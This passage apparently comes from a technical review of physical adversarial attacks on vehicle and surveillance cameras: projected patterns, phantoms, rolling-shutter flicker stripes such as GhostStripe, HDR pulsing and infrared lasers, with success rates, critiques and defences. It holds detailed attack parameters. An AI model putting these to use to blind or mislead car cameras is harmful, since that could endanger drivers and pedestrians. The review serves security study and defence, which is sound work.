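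They calculated a separate pattern to attack each of four networks. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors. GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN are small classifiers for German and American road signs, and their input was cropped to the sign. The table gives the percentage of video frames in which the network did not report a stop sign. The values in the second column were calculated by applying the formula (A + P)/A to the 800 lux from the projector.

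| Ambient light | Greatest brightening | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 times | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 lux | 5.4 times | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 times | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 lux | 2.8 times | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 times | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

These rates come from the paper's comparison of patterns across networks. Its comparison of defences gives mostly higher rates for the two sign classifiers in the same light, for example 56% instead of 44% for GTSRB-CNN at 440 lux. The paper does not explain the difference.

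In the dimmest setting, distance and angle made little difference to the attack, except that Mask R-CNN sometimes still found the sign at close range. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that this detector sometimes recognised a stop sign by its octagonal outline alone. That may explain why it resisted the attack best, because light projected onto a sign cannot change the sign's outline against the background. Mask R-CNN is also up to 14 times slower than YOLOv3, which makes it less attractive for a car.

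At the brighter settings, some of the missed signs had little to do with the calculated pattern. At 440 lux, GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in 43.7% of frames under its own pattern, but also in 40.3% under the pattern made for YOLOv3 and 41.1% under the one for Mask R-CNN. At 120 lux, it never missed the sign under those two patterns. Something else in the bright setting, perhaps the floodlight that Lovisotto and colleagues added to raise the light level, must account for much of the 43.7%. They report the networks' miss rates without any projection only at 180 lux, where misses were rare, so the size of this effect at 440 lux is unknown.

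How well a pattern worked also depended heavily on the network. At 120 lux, the pattern made for LISA-CNN hid the sign from that network in every frame, but in no frame from a copy that the researchers had retrained from scratch. Patterns transferred better between the two detectors. At 120 lux, the pattern for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, and the pattern for YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4%. Google's commercial image-recognition service missed the sign in every frame tested at 120 lux with either detector's pattern. This is the best evidence that SLAP can work as a black-box attack. At 600 lux, the service missed the sign in 16% to 24% of frames, depending on the pattern, but without a figure for the bare sign, it is unclear how many of those misses the attack caused.

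Lovisotto and colleagues also ran a road test shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux. They reused the patterns from the lecture theatre and drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. From 18 metres away to about 7 metres, where the sign left the picture, both sign classifiers missed it in every frame and both detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The test shows that an attacker can prepare patterns in advance for a given light level. It did not cover brighter conditions, and the projector again stood about two metres from the sign, where a driver would probably see it.

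The farther a projector is from the sign, the more powerful it has to be. Lovisotto and colleagues assumed that it must deliver 800 lux to the sign when ambient light is 120 lux. They calculated that a projector costing a few thousand dollars could do this from 7.5 metres, and one costing about $44,000 from 13 metres. They consider the attack practical when ambient light is below about 400 lux, as it is near sunrise or sunset or on dark overcast days. That threshold is too high for Mask R-CNN, against which the attack failed in most frames at 300 lux.

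### OPAD: objects that resist

SLAP only has to lower the score for one label, whereas Gnanasambandam and colleagues attempted targeted alteration attacks on everyday objects with OPAD ("optical adversarial attack"). OPAD applies one step of an ordinary digital attack to the camera's picture, then runs the channel model in reverse to calculate which projector colours would produce the altered picture. Some of these colours lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the program clips them to this range and runs the model forwards to calculate what the camera would record. It repeats this process 20 times and then projects the finished pattern once, without further trial and error in front of the camera.

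Pixel-by-pixel correction makes the attack succeed more often. In attempts to have a book labelled as 15 other things, OPAD succeeded ten times, while an earlier method that applies the same colour correction to the whole picture succeeded three times.

The main experiment covered four objects and four target labels. For each combination, Gnanasambandam and colleagues made four attempts, using two classifiers and two ways of limiting the size of the change. They knew the classifier's parameters in every attempt. The table gives the number of successes out of four.

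| Target label | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wool | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Buckler (a small shield) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All targets | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

This adds up to 31 of 64 attempts, or 48%, as the paper reports. The main result is that success depends on the object, which the average hides. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute this to optics, saying that the teddy bear and the mug respond poorly to projected light, so few colours can be produced on them. This explanation is plausible for a glazed mug but less convincing for a teddy bear, because the paper lists fabric and rough surfaces among the easy cases.

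The resemblance between object and target also seems to matter. Attacks on the basketball worked best when the target was a round shield, attacks on the mug worked best when it was a jug, and attacks on the teddy bear worked only when it was wool. The classifier is probably easier to fool when the target label already partly fits the object. This pattern is tentative because each combination had only four attempts, but surface reflection may not be the whole explanation.

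The paper's abstract also mentions untargeted attacks, but according to the supplement, all the reported attacks were targeted because the researchers considered untargeted ones much easier.

The patterns OPAD projects are visible to people. A digital attacker can use the smallest change that flips the label, but a projected change must also be large enough to survive losses at the surface and in the camera. Getting the classifier to label the book "comic book" took a weaker pattern than getting it to answer "pretzel", though people could see both patterns.

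### One pattern for many viewpoints

A pattern calculated for one camera position can fail from another. The object's size and shape in the image change, parts of it disappear from view, and a shiny surface reflects different amounts of light in different directions. This is a minor problem for flat signs. One OPAD pattern on a metal stop sign still worked after the camera moved by 30 degrees, and failed only when the camera zoomed out a long way. SLAP accounts for viewpoint by stretching and tilting a flat picture of the sign, but this cannot reproduce how a crumpled jersey looks from the side.

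Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, replaced the flat picture with a three-dimensional model of the scene. They photographed it from 18 positions under several projected patterns and fitted a large number of small, soft-edged discs to the photographs. Each disc has a position, an orientation, a size, an opacity, a colour and a roughness. From these, a program predicts the recorded colour as

(L_out + L_amb)^(1/γ), limited to values between 0 and 1,

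where L_out is the projector light that the surface sends towards the camera, L_amb is the remaining light from the scene, and γ describes the camera's brightness curve. The sum has the same form as V · M(f) + b, but both terms now depend on the direction from which the camera looks.

The search starts from uniform grey and takes 30 steps. At each step, the program renders the scene from all 18 positions and runs three classifiers on the images. If the attack is too weak for any combination of position and classifier, or the colour change is still within its limit, the program adjusts the pattern to strengthen the attack. Otherwise it makes the pattern less noticeable. The result is a single pattern for all positions and all three classifiers.

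Han and colleagues tested five scenes with a real projector and camera, each from 20 new camera positions. With three classifiers and three limits on the colour change, this made 900 attempts for each kind of attack. They compared VIPA with two earlier methods that calculate their patterns for a single camera position.

| Method | Patterns | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | one per classifier | 58.33% | 7.22% |
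| CAPAA | one for all three classifiers | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA, restricted version | one per classifier | 67.11% | 21.78% |
| VIPA | one for all three classifiers | 74.89% | 32.00% |

A shared pattern did better than separate ones, even though each separate pattern had only one network to fool. Perhaps features that matter to several networks also survive small errors in the scene model. The test used the same three classifiers as the search, so the results don't show how well VIPA would work against an unknown network.

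Han and colleagues ran a second experiment in three new scenes to test whether additional viewpoints help. They varied only the number of positions used in the search.

| Positions used in the search | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% |

The benefit is clear and had not levelled off at 18 positions. But the same method with 18 positions reached 74.89% in the first five scenes and 90.93% in these three, so the choice of scene made about as much difference as the choice between VIPA and the older methods. A single success rate therefore means little unless the scenes are also specified.

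The untargeted success rates may also include errors that the attack didn't cause. Han and colleagues treated the label a classifier returned most often under grey light as the correct one. If the classifier returned a different label from an awkward angle even without the attack, that view would still count as a successful attack.

"View-invariant" here mainly refers to angle. The paper lists test positions for only one scene, an envelope, where the camera moved up to 57 degrees to the side but stayed between 63 and 75 centimetres away. A car approaching a sign changes its distance far more than its angle. The visibility measure is also narrow, because it compares the pattern with the same scene under grey projector light. A low value means the pattern is hard to see within that light, but a person could still notice that a projector is lighting the object.

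The scene model failed on dark surfaces and complicated shapes such as a leafy plant, and a slight movement of the object could force the researchers to start again. Preparation took 45 minutes to an hour per scene. In one targeted attack, no method could get a teddy bear labelled "sunscreen". Han and colleagues attribute this to the large difference in appearance between the two classes, which supports the view that optics alone do not explain why OPAD's teddy bear resisted attack.

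### Phantoms: ordinary pictures taken as real

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected ordinary pictures of people, cars and signs, or displayed them on a screen, and observed the reactions of driver-assistance systems, which warn the driver or take over part of the driving. The researchers call such a picture a *phantom*, an object without depth that the system treats as real. Showing a phantom to a car is a creation attack, and they needed neither a channel model nor a search to do it.

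Researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 miles per hour. The car braked to 14 miles per hour. In another test, they placed a television beside a parked car to simulate a digital billboard and played an advertisement with a stop sign inserted for at most half a second. Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Both attacks succeeded at the system level because the car changed speed, but they were demonstrations without a reported success rate. A screen avoids the limits of projecting onto a surface, because it emits its own light and can show almost any colour.

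In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on car camera with a small display that shows the speed limit and gives warnings but does not steer or brake. They projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove past at about 25 km/h. The device could register a sign shown for only a tenth of a second. It accepted signs in every colour they tried, including black and white, so a projection that comes out pale or tinted can still work. It rejected all seven wrong shapes, such as a triangle and a star.

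They also made 20 drives for every hour of the day. The device registered projected signs at all hours, but most reliably in the evening and at night. A white screen is close to the ideal surface, so a brick wall at noon would probably give worse results. For a more realistic demonstration, they mounted the projector on a drone and projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building in a 30 km/h street, and the device displayed 90.

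Nassi and colleagues also projected signs with 21 unusual speed limits. The device ignored 15 and displayed a limit for the other six, usually a nearby real one, such as 70 for a projected 71. The results in their table don't clearly support their conclusion that signs with impossible speed limits fool the device.

Defences against adversarial examples either use the traces left by the added change Δ or try to make the network insensitive to it. They don't apply to phantoms, which are not adversarial examples because they have no Δ. A classifier that labels a projected picture of a stop sign "stop sign" is correct, and the only error is assuming that the sign is real.

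Training a network to ignore small changes would therefore not change how it classifies a phantom, and might even help it recognise a faint one. Randomly resizing the picture doesn't remove a sign that people can read. Another kind of defence cuts out the region that determined the label, pastes it into other pictures, and raises an alarm if they get the same label. SLAP usually evades this defence because its pattern covers the whole sign. The defence can't distinguish a phantom from a genuine stop sign, because pasting either into another picture would transfer its label.

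A defence against phantoms has to establish whether the object is really there. Nassi and colleagues built a detector that examines an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth in the camera image. Distance sensors could in principle also check whether the object is there, but the Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors and still braked for the projected pedestrian. The researchers suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to objects the camera detects even if no other sensor does. They infer this from the car's behaviour, not from its software. If they are right, the policy prevents the car from hitting pedestrians whom only the camera detects, but also makes it brake for projected images.

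## Flickering light and cameras that expose row by row

Unlike a picture projected onto a road sign, a lamp's flicker is invisible to people if it is fast enough. The eye starts to merge flashes into steady light somewhere between 50 and 90 flashes a second. Most cameras record a picture one row after another, so rows that are collecting light during a flash come out brighter than the others, and the picture shows stripes where a person sees an evenly lit object.

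### How flicker becomes stripes

A *rolling shutter* exposes each row of the sensor slightly later than the row above it. The sensor does this electronically, by clearing each row, letting it collect light for a set time and then reading it. CMOS sensors, the type in most modern cameras, usually work this way because they have no memory to hold a whole picture during readout (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, *They See Me Rollin'*, 2021). Leaving out the memory keeps the sensors cheap.

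If a sensor has N rows, needs a readout time t_r for each row and exposes each row for a time t_e, the capture time of a picture is

t_cap = N · t_r + t_e.

A phone camera with 3,024 rows, a readout time of 10 microseconds per row and an exposure of 1/2000 of a second takes 30.7 milliseconds to capture an image. Its last row starts to collect light about 30 milliseconds after its first.

Let f(t) be the brightness of the attacker's lamp at time t, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). A row y that starts at time t_y records the average of f over its own exposure,

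g(y) = (1/t_e) · ∫ f(t) dt, taken from t_y to t_y + t_e,

and each pixel in that row has the value

I = I_amb + I_sig · g(y).

I_amb is the picture under ambient light alone, and I_sig is the picture under the lamp alone at full brightness. The attacker can calculate I_sig from two photographs, one with the lamp off and one with it fully on. All pixels in a row share the same g(y), so the attacker can draw only horizontal bands, each with a single translucent colour.

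A shorter exposure makes these bands sharper. Suppose the lamp flashes for 0.1 milliseconds and each row starts 10 microseconds after the one above. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, about 1,000 rows are collecting light when the flash comes. The flash fills only a hundredth of each row's exposure, so a third of the phone's picture becomes imperceptibly lighter. With an exposure of 0.5 milliseconds, the same flash reaches only about 60 rows and fills up to a fifth of their exposure, producing a distinct stripe.

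Ordinary lamps that run on mains current accidentally leave stripes in pictures with short exposures. *BurstDeflicker* (2025), a collection of 4,000 such pictures, notes that the stripes also impair object detection and tracking. *RIFLE* (2025), a paper on removing similar bands from phone pictures of dimmed screens, describes them as usually straight and grey.

### Room lighting that changes an object's label

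Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) used the effect for a targeted alteration attack in *Invisible Perturbations*. They lit everyday objects with two coloured LEDs, photographed the objects with a phone, and gave the pictures to ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier whose parameters they knew.

The light signal is a list of brightness values for red, green and blue. The phone's picture is shrunk before it reaches the classifier, with every twelve rows becoming one, so the lamp can hold each value for twelve row delays. This leaves roughly 257 values per colour. Because the formula for I is differentiable, a program can use its gradient to improve these values step by step, as in SLAP.

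The attacker doesn't know when the phone will take the picture. If the lamp is halfway through its signal at that moment, the pattern starts in the middle and wraps round from the bottom of the picture to the top. Sayles and colleagues therefore designed the signal by averaging over random starting points, camera angles, small changes in brightness and errors in colour, so that it should work wherever the stripes land.

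Sayles and colleagues found that they couldn't choose target labels at random, because horizontal stripes can't imitate every object. They first ran a short untargeted attack to see which labels the classifier's predictions shifted towards, discarded those too similar to the correct label, and chose targets from the rest. The table gives the emulated success rates for each object's three leading targets.

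| Object | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | Perfume, 99% | Candle, 98% | Ping-pong ball, 79% |
| Street sign | Monitor, 99% | Park bench, 99% | Lipstick, 84% |
| Soccer ball | Pinwheel, 96% | Goblet, 78% | Helmet, 66% |
| Rifle | Bow, 76% | Tripod, 65% | Binoculars, 35% |
| Teddy bear | Tennis ball, 92% | Acorn, 75% | Eraser, 47% |

The 79% average covers only labels that were selected because they were easy to reach. If an attacker needs one particular label, such as "umbrella" for a rifle, there may be no signal that produces it.

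In tests with a real camera, photographing the mug from many angles and distances, the attack made the classifier label it "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72% of 194 photographs at 1/750. Without the attack signal, the classifier labelled the mug correctly in every test condition, so its ordinary mistakes do not inflate these rates. In a separate test of exposure times, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time at 1/750 and shorter, presumably because the viewpoint varied less. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

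Brighter surroundings also weakened the attack. A signal designed for a wide range of lighting conditions failed altogether in the calculation, so the attacker has to prepare several signals and switch between them. Sayles and colleagues expect the attack to be used indoors or in low light, for instance by someone who hijacks a smart bulb to get past a home camera.

### A laser aimed at the camera

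Outdoors, an attacker rarely controls the lighting. Köhler and colleagues instead pointed a laser at the camera's lens and switched it rapidly on and off. Each pulse brightens approximately

(t_e + t_on) / t_r

rows, where t_on is the length of the pulse. This agreed closely with measurements on two cameras. The attacker needs the exposure time to use the formula, and can estimate it because automatic exposure makes it inversely proportional to the ambient light. Köhler and colleagues' values for one surveillance camera imply an exposure of 0.6 milliseconds at 400 lux, around sunset, so even a very short pulse covers 34 rows. At 10 lux the exposure would be 25 milliseconds, and the same pulse would cover the whole picture. In the dark, the attack thus turns into ordinary blinding.

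The researchers pointed the laser at eight cameras filming a printed street scene. It produced stripes in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras, including a phone and several home-security cameras, but not in those from the eighth, which exposes all its rows together.

An attacker who can't see the camera's picture can't choose where the stripes fall, so the attack aims to hide whatever objects are in view. To measure its effect, Köhler and colleagues recorded stripes in near darkness and laid them over frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos. They ran two object detectors, SSD and the slower, more accurate Faster R-CNN, on the roughly seven million altered frames. An object counted as hidden if the detector had found it in the original frame but drew no box in the altered frame that overlapped enough with the original box.

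Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few broad ones with the same total laser light, probably because they break up the fine detail that detectors rely on. The strongest setting hid up to 90% of objects from SSD and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives 75%, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

These results are emulated, although the stripes came from a real camera. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge that laying a recorded stripe over a finished frame leaves out any reaction of the camera's exposure control or autofocus. The strongest setting is also conspicuous. According to their formula, it puts fifteen stripes of about 40 rows each into a 1,080-row picture, so laser light reaches more than half of it.

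This matters for their claim that the attack is stealthier than blinding. They raised an alarm if consecutive frames differed more than they do in normal footage. One such measure, set to give no false alarms, detected every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks. That comparison used an exposure of 32 microseconds, typical of a sunny day for this camera. The 90% comes from an exposure of 200 microseconds, typical of a cloudy day, and the detection scores they report for that exposure are for pulses about fifty times shorter. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that one attack can be hard to notice and also hide nearly everything.

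Köhler and colleagues also inserted the stripes into the camera picture of a simulated self-driving car. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the collision rate rose from 5% to 67% with SSD and to 47% with Faster R-CNN. With a cyclist, it rose from 15% to 65% with SSD and from 0% to 97% with Faster R-CNN. They describe 50 runs per scenario, which would give multiples of 2%, but none of the non-zero rates is one, so it is unclear how many runs they counted. The simulated car used its lidar, a laser distance sensor, only to work out its own position, and only the camera could detect the pedestrian.

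### Holding the stripes still on a road sign

Sayles and colleagues needed one wrong label in one photograph. A car's camera records frames continuously, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the wrong label must also stay the same from frame to frame. If the classifier labels a sign "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" within a second, the car's software may treat the changes as a fault and hand control to the driver or pull over. Guo, Wu and colleagues call an attack *stable* if it produces the same wrong label over enough consecutive frames.

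To keep the stripes in place from frame to frame, an attacker has to match the timing of the light signal to the camera's frame rate. Suppose the phone with 3,024 rows films 30 frames a second. A new frame starts every 33.3 milliseconds, but a light signal as long as one capture lasts only 30.7. If the lamp repeats the signal without a pause, each repetition starts 2.6 milliseconds earlier, relative to the frame, than the one before. At 10 microseconds per row, the stripes move up about 260 rows with each new frame, so the classifier receives a different pattern every time. Adding a 2.6-millisecond pause after each repetition makes the signal as long as the frame period and keeps the stripes still.

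They stand still in the picture, however, while the sign does not. As the car approaches, the sign grows and moves towards the edge, so it passes through the stationary stripes. The number of rows it covers is

N_sign = (focal length · sign height / distance) · (rows / sensor height).

With the camera that Guo and colleagues used, a sign 75 centimetres high covers about 94 rows of the image at 32 metres and 300 at 10 metres. The lamp's signal must therefore last about 3.2 times as long at 10 metres as at 32, and it must play while the camera is exposing the rows that show the sign.

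Their system, GhostStripe, does this with LEDs that light the sign from nearby and a roadside rangefinder that measures the distance to the car. Like SLAP's projector, the LEDs don't have to be aimed at a moving lens. The attacker must know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate in advance.

GhostStripe has two versions. The untargeted version matches the length of the signal to the camera's frame rate, so the stripes stay still, but it can't detect when a frame begins. The stripes may therefore settle at any height on the sign, and their position determines which wrong label appears. The targeted version fixes the position with a sensor clamped to the power wire of the car's camera. The current in the wire rises briefly once per frame, and the sensor signals each rise to the lamp by radio. Someone, such as a mechanic working with the attacker, has to fit the sensor,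 so the targeted version is not fully remote, although the attacker doesn't touch the camera during the attack.

In the main outdoor test, a car drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daytime weather. It went from 32 to 10 metres away from the sign in about eight seconds, or some 240 frames. A YOLO detector located the sign, and a small network trained on German traffic signs labelled it. The table's first column gives the average share of frames with any wrong label. The second gives the average share with the same wrong label, which is the most frequent one in each drive for untargeted attacks and "priority road", the label the researchers had chosen, for targeted attacks.

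| Attack | Any wrong label | Same wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Optimised stripes without timing control, after Sayles and colleagues | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Untargeted GhostStripe, white-box | 81.5% | about 50% |
| Untargeted GhostStripe, black-box | 73.4% | about 50% |
| Targeted GhostStripe without vehicle tracking | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Targeted GhostStripe, white-box | at least 89.5% | 83.2% |
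| Targeted GhostStripe, black-box | at least 89.5% | 82.4% |

The stripes without timing control show why stability should be measured separately from the error rate. They caused an error in more than half of the frames, but the labels changed so often that no single wrong label appeared in as many as a quarter of the frames. In the untargeted attack, the wrong label was the same in about half of the frames, which is more stable but still not very stable.

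Guo and colleagues' headline rates, up to 94% of frames for the untargeted attack and up to 97% for the targeted one, come from the best drives. Both rates count frames given the same wrong label, and the averages on that measure are about 50% and 83%. The untargeted attack's results were also uneven. In the white-box setting, its median rate of any wrong label was 96.8% but its mean was 81.5%, so it must have worked much less well on a minority of drives. An attacker with one chance at one car can't know beforehand whether the stripes will settle in a good position.

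The test has better controls than many. Without the attack, the classifier labelled the signs correctly in all frames, so the errors come from the stripes. The detector still found the sign during the attack, so the researchers didn't have to crop it by hand, which the GhostImage experiments required. Driving at 20 or 30 km/h made no noticeable difference. But Guo and colleagues didn't connect the classifier to a driving system, because they knew of no public one that responds to traffic signs seen by its camera. It is therefore unknown whether an attack that works in 83% of frames would be enough for system-level success.

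The attack worked less well at longer distances and with longer exposures, as the mechanism predicts. With a readout time of 30 microseconds per row, an exposure of one millisecond smears every change in the light over 33 rows. Those rows cover a third of the sign at 32 metres, but only a ninth at 10 metres. The sign got the attacker's chosen label in 46.7% of frames when the camera first saw it, and in more than 80% within 25 metres. In a scale model of the road, the targeted attack worked over the whole distance with exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500 it worked only when the sign was nearer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never worked. Guo and colleagues argue that cars need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second anyway to avoid motion blur. This is plausible by day, but at night a camera may need a longer exposure.

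The attack's success also depended on the sign and the target label. With a stationary camera at 16 metres, the white-box attack turned a stop sign into "speed limit 30 km/h" in 99.1% of frames and into "end of no passing" in 72.8%. A yield sign, with its unusual triangular outline, could be turned into only one conflicting label in more than 60% of frames. In the black-box version, the attacker owns a working copy of the classifier and can query it freely, but is limited to five to ten broad stripes per colour. This version worked just as well for some pairs of sign and target label but rarely succeeded for others. The white-box attack turned an 80 km/h sign into "stop" in 99.6% of frames, while the black-box attack did so in only 10.9%. The two versions had similar averages in the road test because it used a pair of signs on which both work well.

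Traffic lights are a simpler target, because their meaning depends on colour and a single stripe may be enough. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a laser pointed at the camera puts one coloured stripe over the light in the image. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which summarises such attacks, reports that turning green into red is easier than the reverse. Turning red into green is more dangerous, because it can send a car into crossing traffic rather than make it stop without reason.

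### Whether people would notice

Sayles and colleagues call their stripes invisible, as do Guo and colleagues. A person looking at the object doesn't see stripes, which is an advantage over a projected pattern, but does see the lamp and whatever light it adds to the object on average. In Sayles and colleagues' set-up, switching the LEDs from off to fully on nearly doubled the average brightness of the picture. If the signal contains more of one colour than of the others, the object also looks tinted. Outdoors, the LEDs have to be bright enough to show up in daylight, and GhostStripe used thirty of them for one sign. A driver may take them for ordinary sign lighting, although it is unusual to light a sign in the middle of the day.

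The flicker can also be slow enough to see. The finest changes in the signal last a fraction of a millisecond, but the whole signal repeats about once per frame, or some 30 times a second, which is below the limit of 50 to 90 flashes a second up to which people see flicker. If the upper half of the pattern is brighter than the lower half, the lamp visibly pulses at that rate. Guo and colleagues address this in the untargeted version by filling the pauses with further repetitions of the signal. They don't describe a similar step for the targeted version, in which the lamp lights up only while the camera exposes the rows with the sign. For a sign that covers 150 rows, the lamp is on for 5.5 of every 33 milliseconds, which people could probably see.

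Neither group tested its attack on human observers. Sayles and colleagues assumed that their design made the attack invisible, so they did not limit the strength of the stripes. Guo and colleagues suggested a study in which people would compare the flickering lamp with ordinary lighting, stickers and an untouched sign.

### Changing how the sensor exposes

A *global shutter* exposes all rows at the same time, which prevents the stripes. A flickering lamp then changes the brightness or colour of the whole picture, and a pulsed laser only blinds the camera. A global-shutter sensor needs extra memory to store the picture until it has read every row, which makes the chip larger and more expensive. Köhler and colleagues add that replacing cameras already in use would cost far more than choosing a different sensor at the design stage. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues quantify the difference.

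The sensor could also keep its rolling shutter but expose the rows in a shuffled or random order. The attacker's signal would land on scattered rows instead of forming the intended stripes. Guo and colleagues mention this defence without testing it. A survey of security research on vehicle cameras by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) lists one study of rolling-shutter attacks that proposes it. This defence also requires a new sensor design. Neighbouring rows would record a moving object at quite different times, so its edges would look jagged. The added light would remain in the picture as noise, which might still cause an untargeted error.

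Longer exposures need no new hardware, and both Sayles and colleagues' attack and the targeted version of GhostStripe failed when the exposure was long enough. But longer exposures also increase motion blur. A car at 100 km/h travels 11 centimetres in 1/250 of a second. In bright light, a long exposure also requires a smaller aperture or a darker filter to avoid overexposure.

Car makers already have a reason to accept this drawback to some degree. Many traffic lights and brake lights use LEDs that flash rapidly, and a short exposure can miss them if it falls while they are off. Kühr and colleagues report that many automotive sensors therefore include flicker mitigation. Methods include lengthening the exposure and combining several exposures. Either might blur an attacker's stripes, but none of the reports on the three experiments describes a test with flicker mitigation.

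Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR), which merges a short exposure that preserves bright areas with longer ones that preserve dark areas. This merging creates a weakness because the software relies on steady lighting. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed light at such cameras so that the exposures in each set received different amounts of it. On some cameras, the software responded to the extra light by producing a nearly black picture.

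The effect varied widely among cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under a continuous light of the same measured strength, while others were much brighter. On a battery-powered home camera, a third of the frames were that dark. This camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, as if it were in darkness, but never did so under continuous or randomly timed light, which makes the attack a modest success at the system level. Images from other cameras only became brighter or lost contrast in places. On a camera without HDR, more than a quarter of the frames darkened by at least half, so HDR merging can't account for the whole effect. In simulated daylight, the attack changed image brightness by less than about 8%.

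A global shutter would probably not prevent this, because the camera would still take the exposures one after another. Domeke and colleagues propose comparing the exposures before merging them and discarding any that doesn't fit with the others. They tested this in a software reconstruction of night scenes with three exposures each. The check found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases without rejecting any clean ones, and reduced the typical error in brightness from 60% to 13%. They have not tried it inside a commercial camera, where the manufacturer would have to build it into the camera's processing.

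## Infrared light that cameras record and people do not see

In the previous experiments, people could not see the pattern in the lamps' flicker, but they could see the lamps and their light on the sign. Using near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible range, largely hides these too.

A pixel registers light when a photon frees an electron in the sensor's silicon, which takes about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so silicon responds to wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres. Human vision ends at about 760 nanometres (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026, *The Spectrum Strikes Back*), but it fades gradually, and a strong source just past that limit can still appear as a dull red glow.

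The sensor distinguishes colours with red, green and blue filters over its pixels. The filters also let some infrared through, so infrared light appears in the picture as a false colour, often purple or magenta. Most cameras therefore have an *infrared-cut filter* in front of the sensor, which passes visible light and blocks infrared. Some designers leave it out because the extra light helps the camera at night. The attacks in this section work only on cameras without the infrared-cut filter.

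### A laser spot on the sign

In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed an infrared laser at traffic signs. The beam makes a round spot, and the sign's slightly rough surface scatters the light in many directions. Laser light waves are in step, so the scattered waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others. A camera without a filter that blocks infrared records the spot as a disc with a grainy texture, called speckle.

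The attacker chooses the spot's horizontal and vertical position, its diameter and the laser's power. Sato and colleagues photographed spots of various sizes and strengths, used an image-interpolation network to generate the spots in between, and pasted the results into pictures of the sign. A program then searched for the settings that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label. The attack is untargeted and black-box. The attacker must know that the car's camera lacks the filter, own a similar camera, and be able to query a similar model for labels and confidence scores.

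In an indoor test at 100 lux, with the laser and camera three metres from the sign, the attack succeeded every time in all eight combinations of sign and model, four with object detectors and four with classifiers. When the researchers aimed the laser at random points instead, at most 20% of attempts on a stop sign succeeded, so the search clearly helped there. On a speed limit sign, random points succeeded in 10% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. For the detector at 100%, the search could not improve the success rate.

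The spot's position in the car's view also affected whether the attack worked. Speckle changes with the viewing angle, and against one of the two stop-sign classifiers the attack failed at every tested distance once the camera was 1.5 metres to the side. A spot tuned to hide the stop sign from YOLOv3 at six metres did not hide it at four, five or seven metres.

Ambient light weakens the spot. Settings calculated for 100 lux stopped working reliably on the stop sign above 230 lux, though they still worked on the white speed limit sign at 300. Outdoors, Sato and colleagues adjusted the settings to the conditions. They kept the laser three metres from the sign at night, at about 120 lux, but moved it to 1.5 metres by day, at 982 lux, and used up to 226 milliwatts. They expect strong sunshine to require more than 500 milliwatts, which would put the laser in the most dangerous safety class. In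 a separate test on a speed limit sign, 26 milliwatts were enough from 25 metres away, but the attack failed beyond that distance.

They then drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5 to 13 km/h. The classifiers returned a wrong label in 85% to 100% of frames at night and in 80% to 100% by day. For the speed limit sign at night, at least 99% of frames had a wrong label, but at most 31% had the one that the simulation had predicted. An attacker could therefore expect an error without knowing whether the car would brake or speed up.

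### A printed pattern in front of an infrared lamp

A round laser spot leaves the attacker few choices, so targeted attacks are difficult. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) replaced the laser with an infrared lamp and put a transparent film in front of it, printed with squares that cast shadows on the sign. For their physical tests, they divided the picture of the sign into a 16-by-16 grid in which each square could be shaded or lit.

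Their channel model describes a lit pixel as

recorded value = V_c + ρ_c · V_r.

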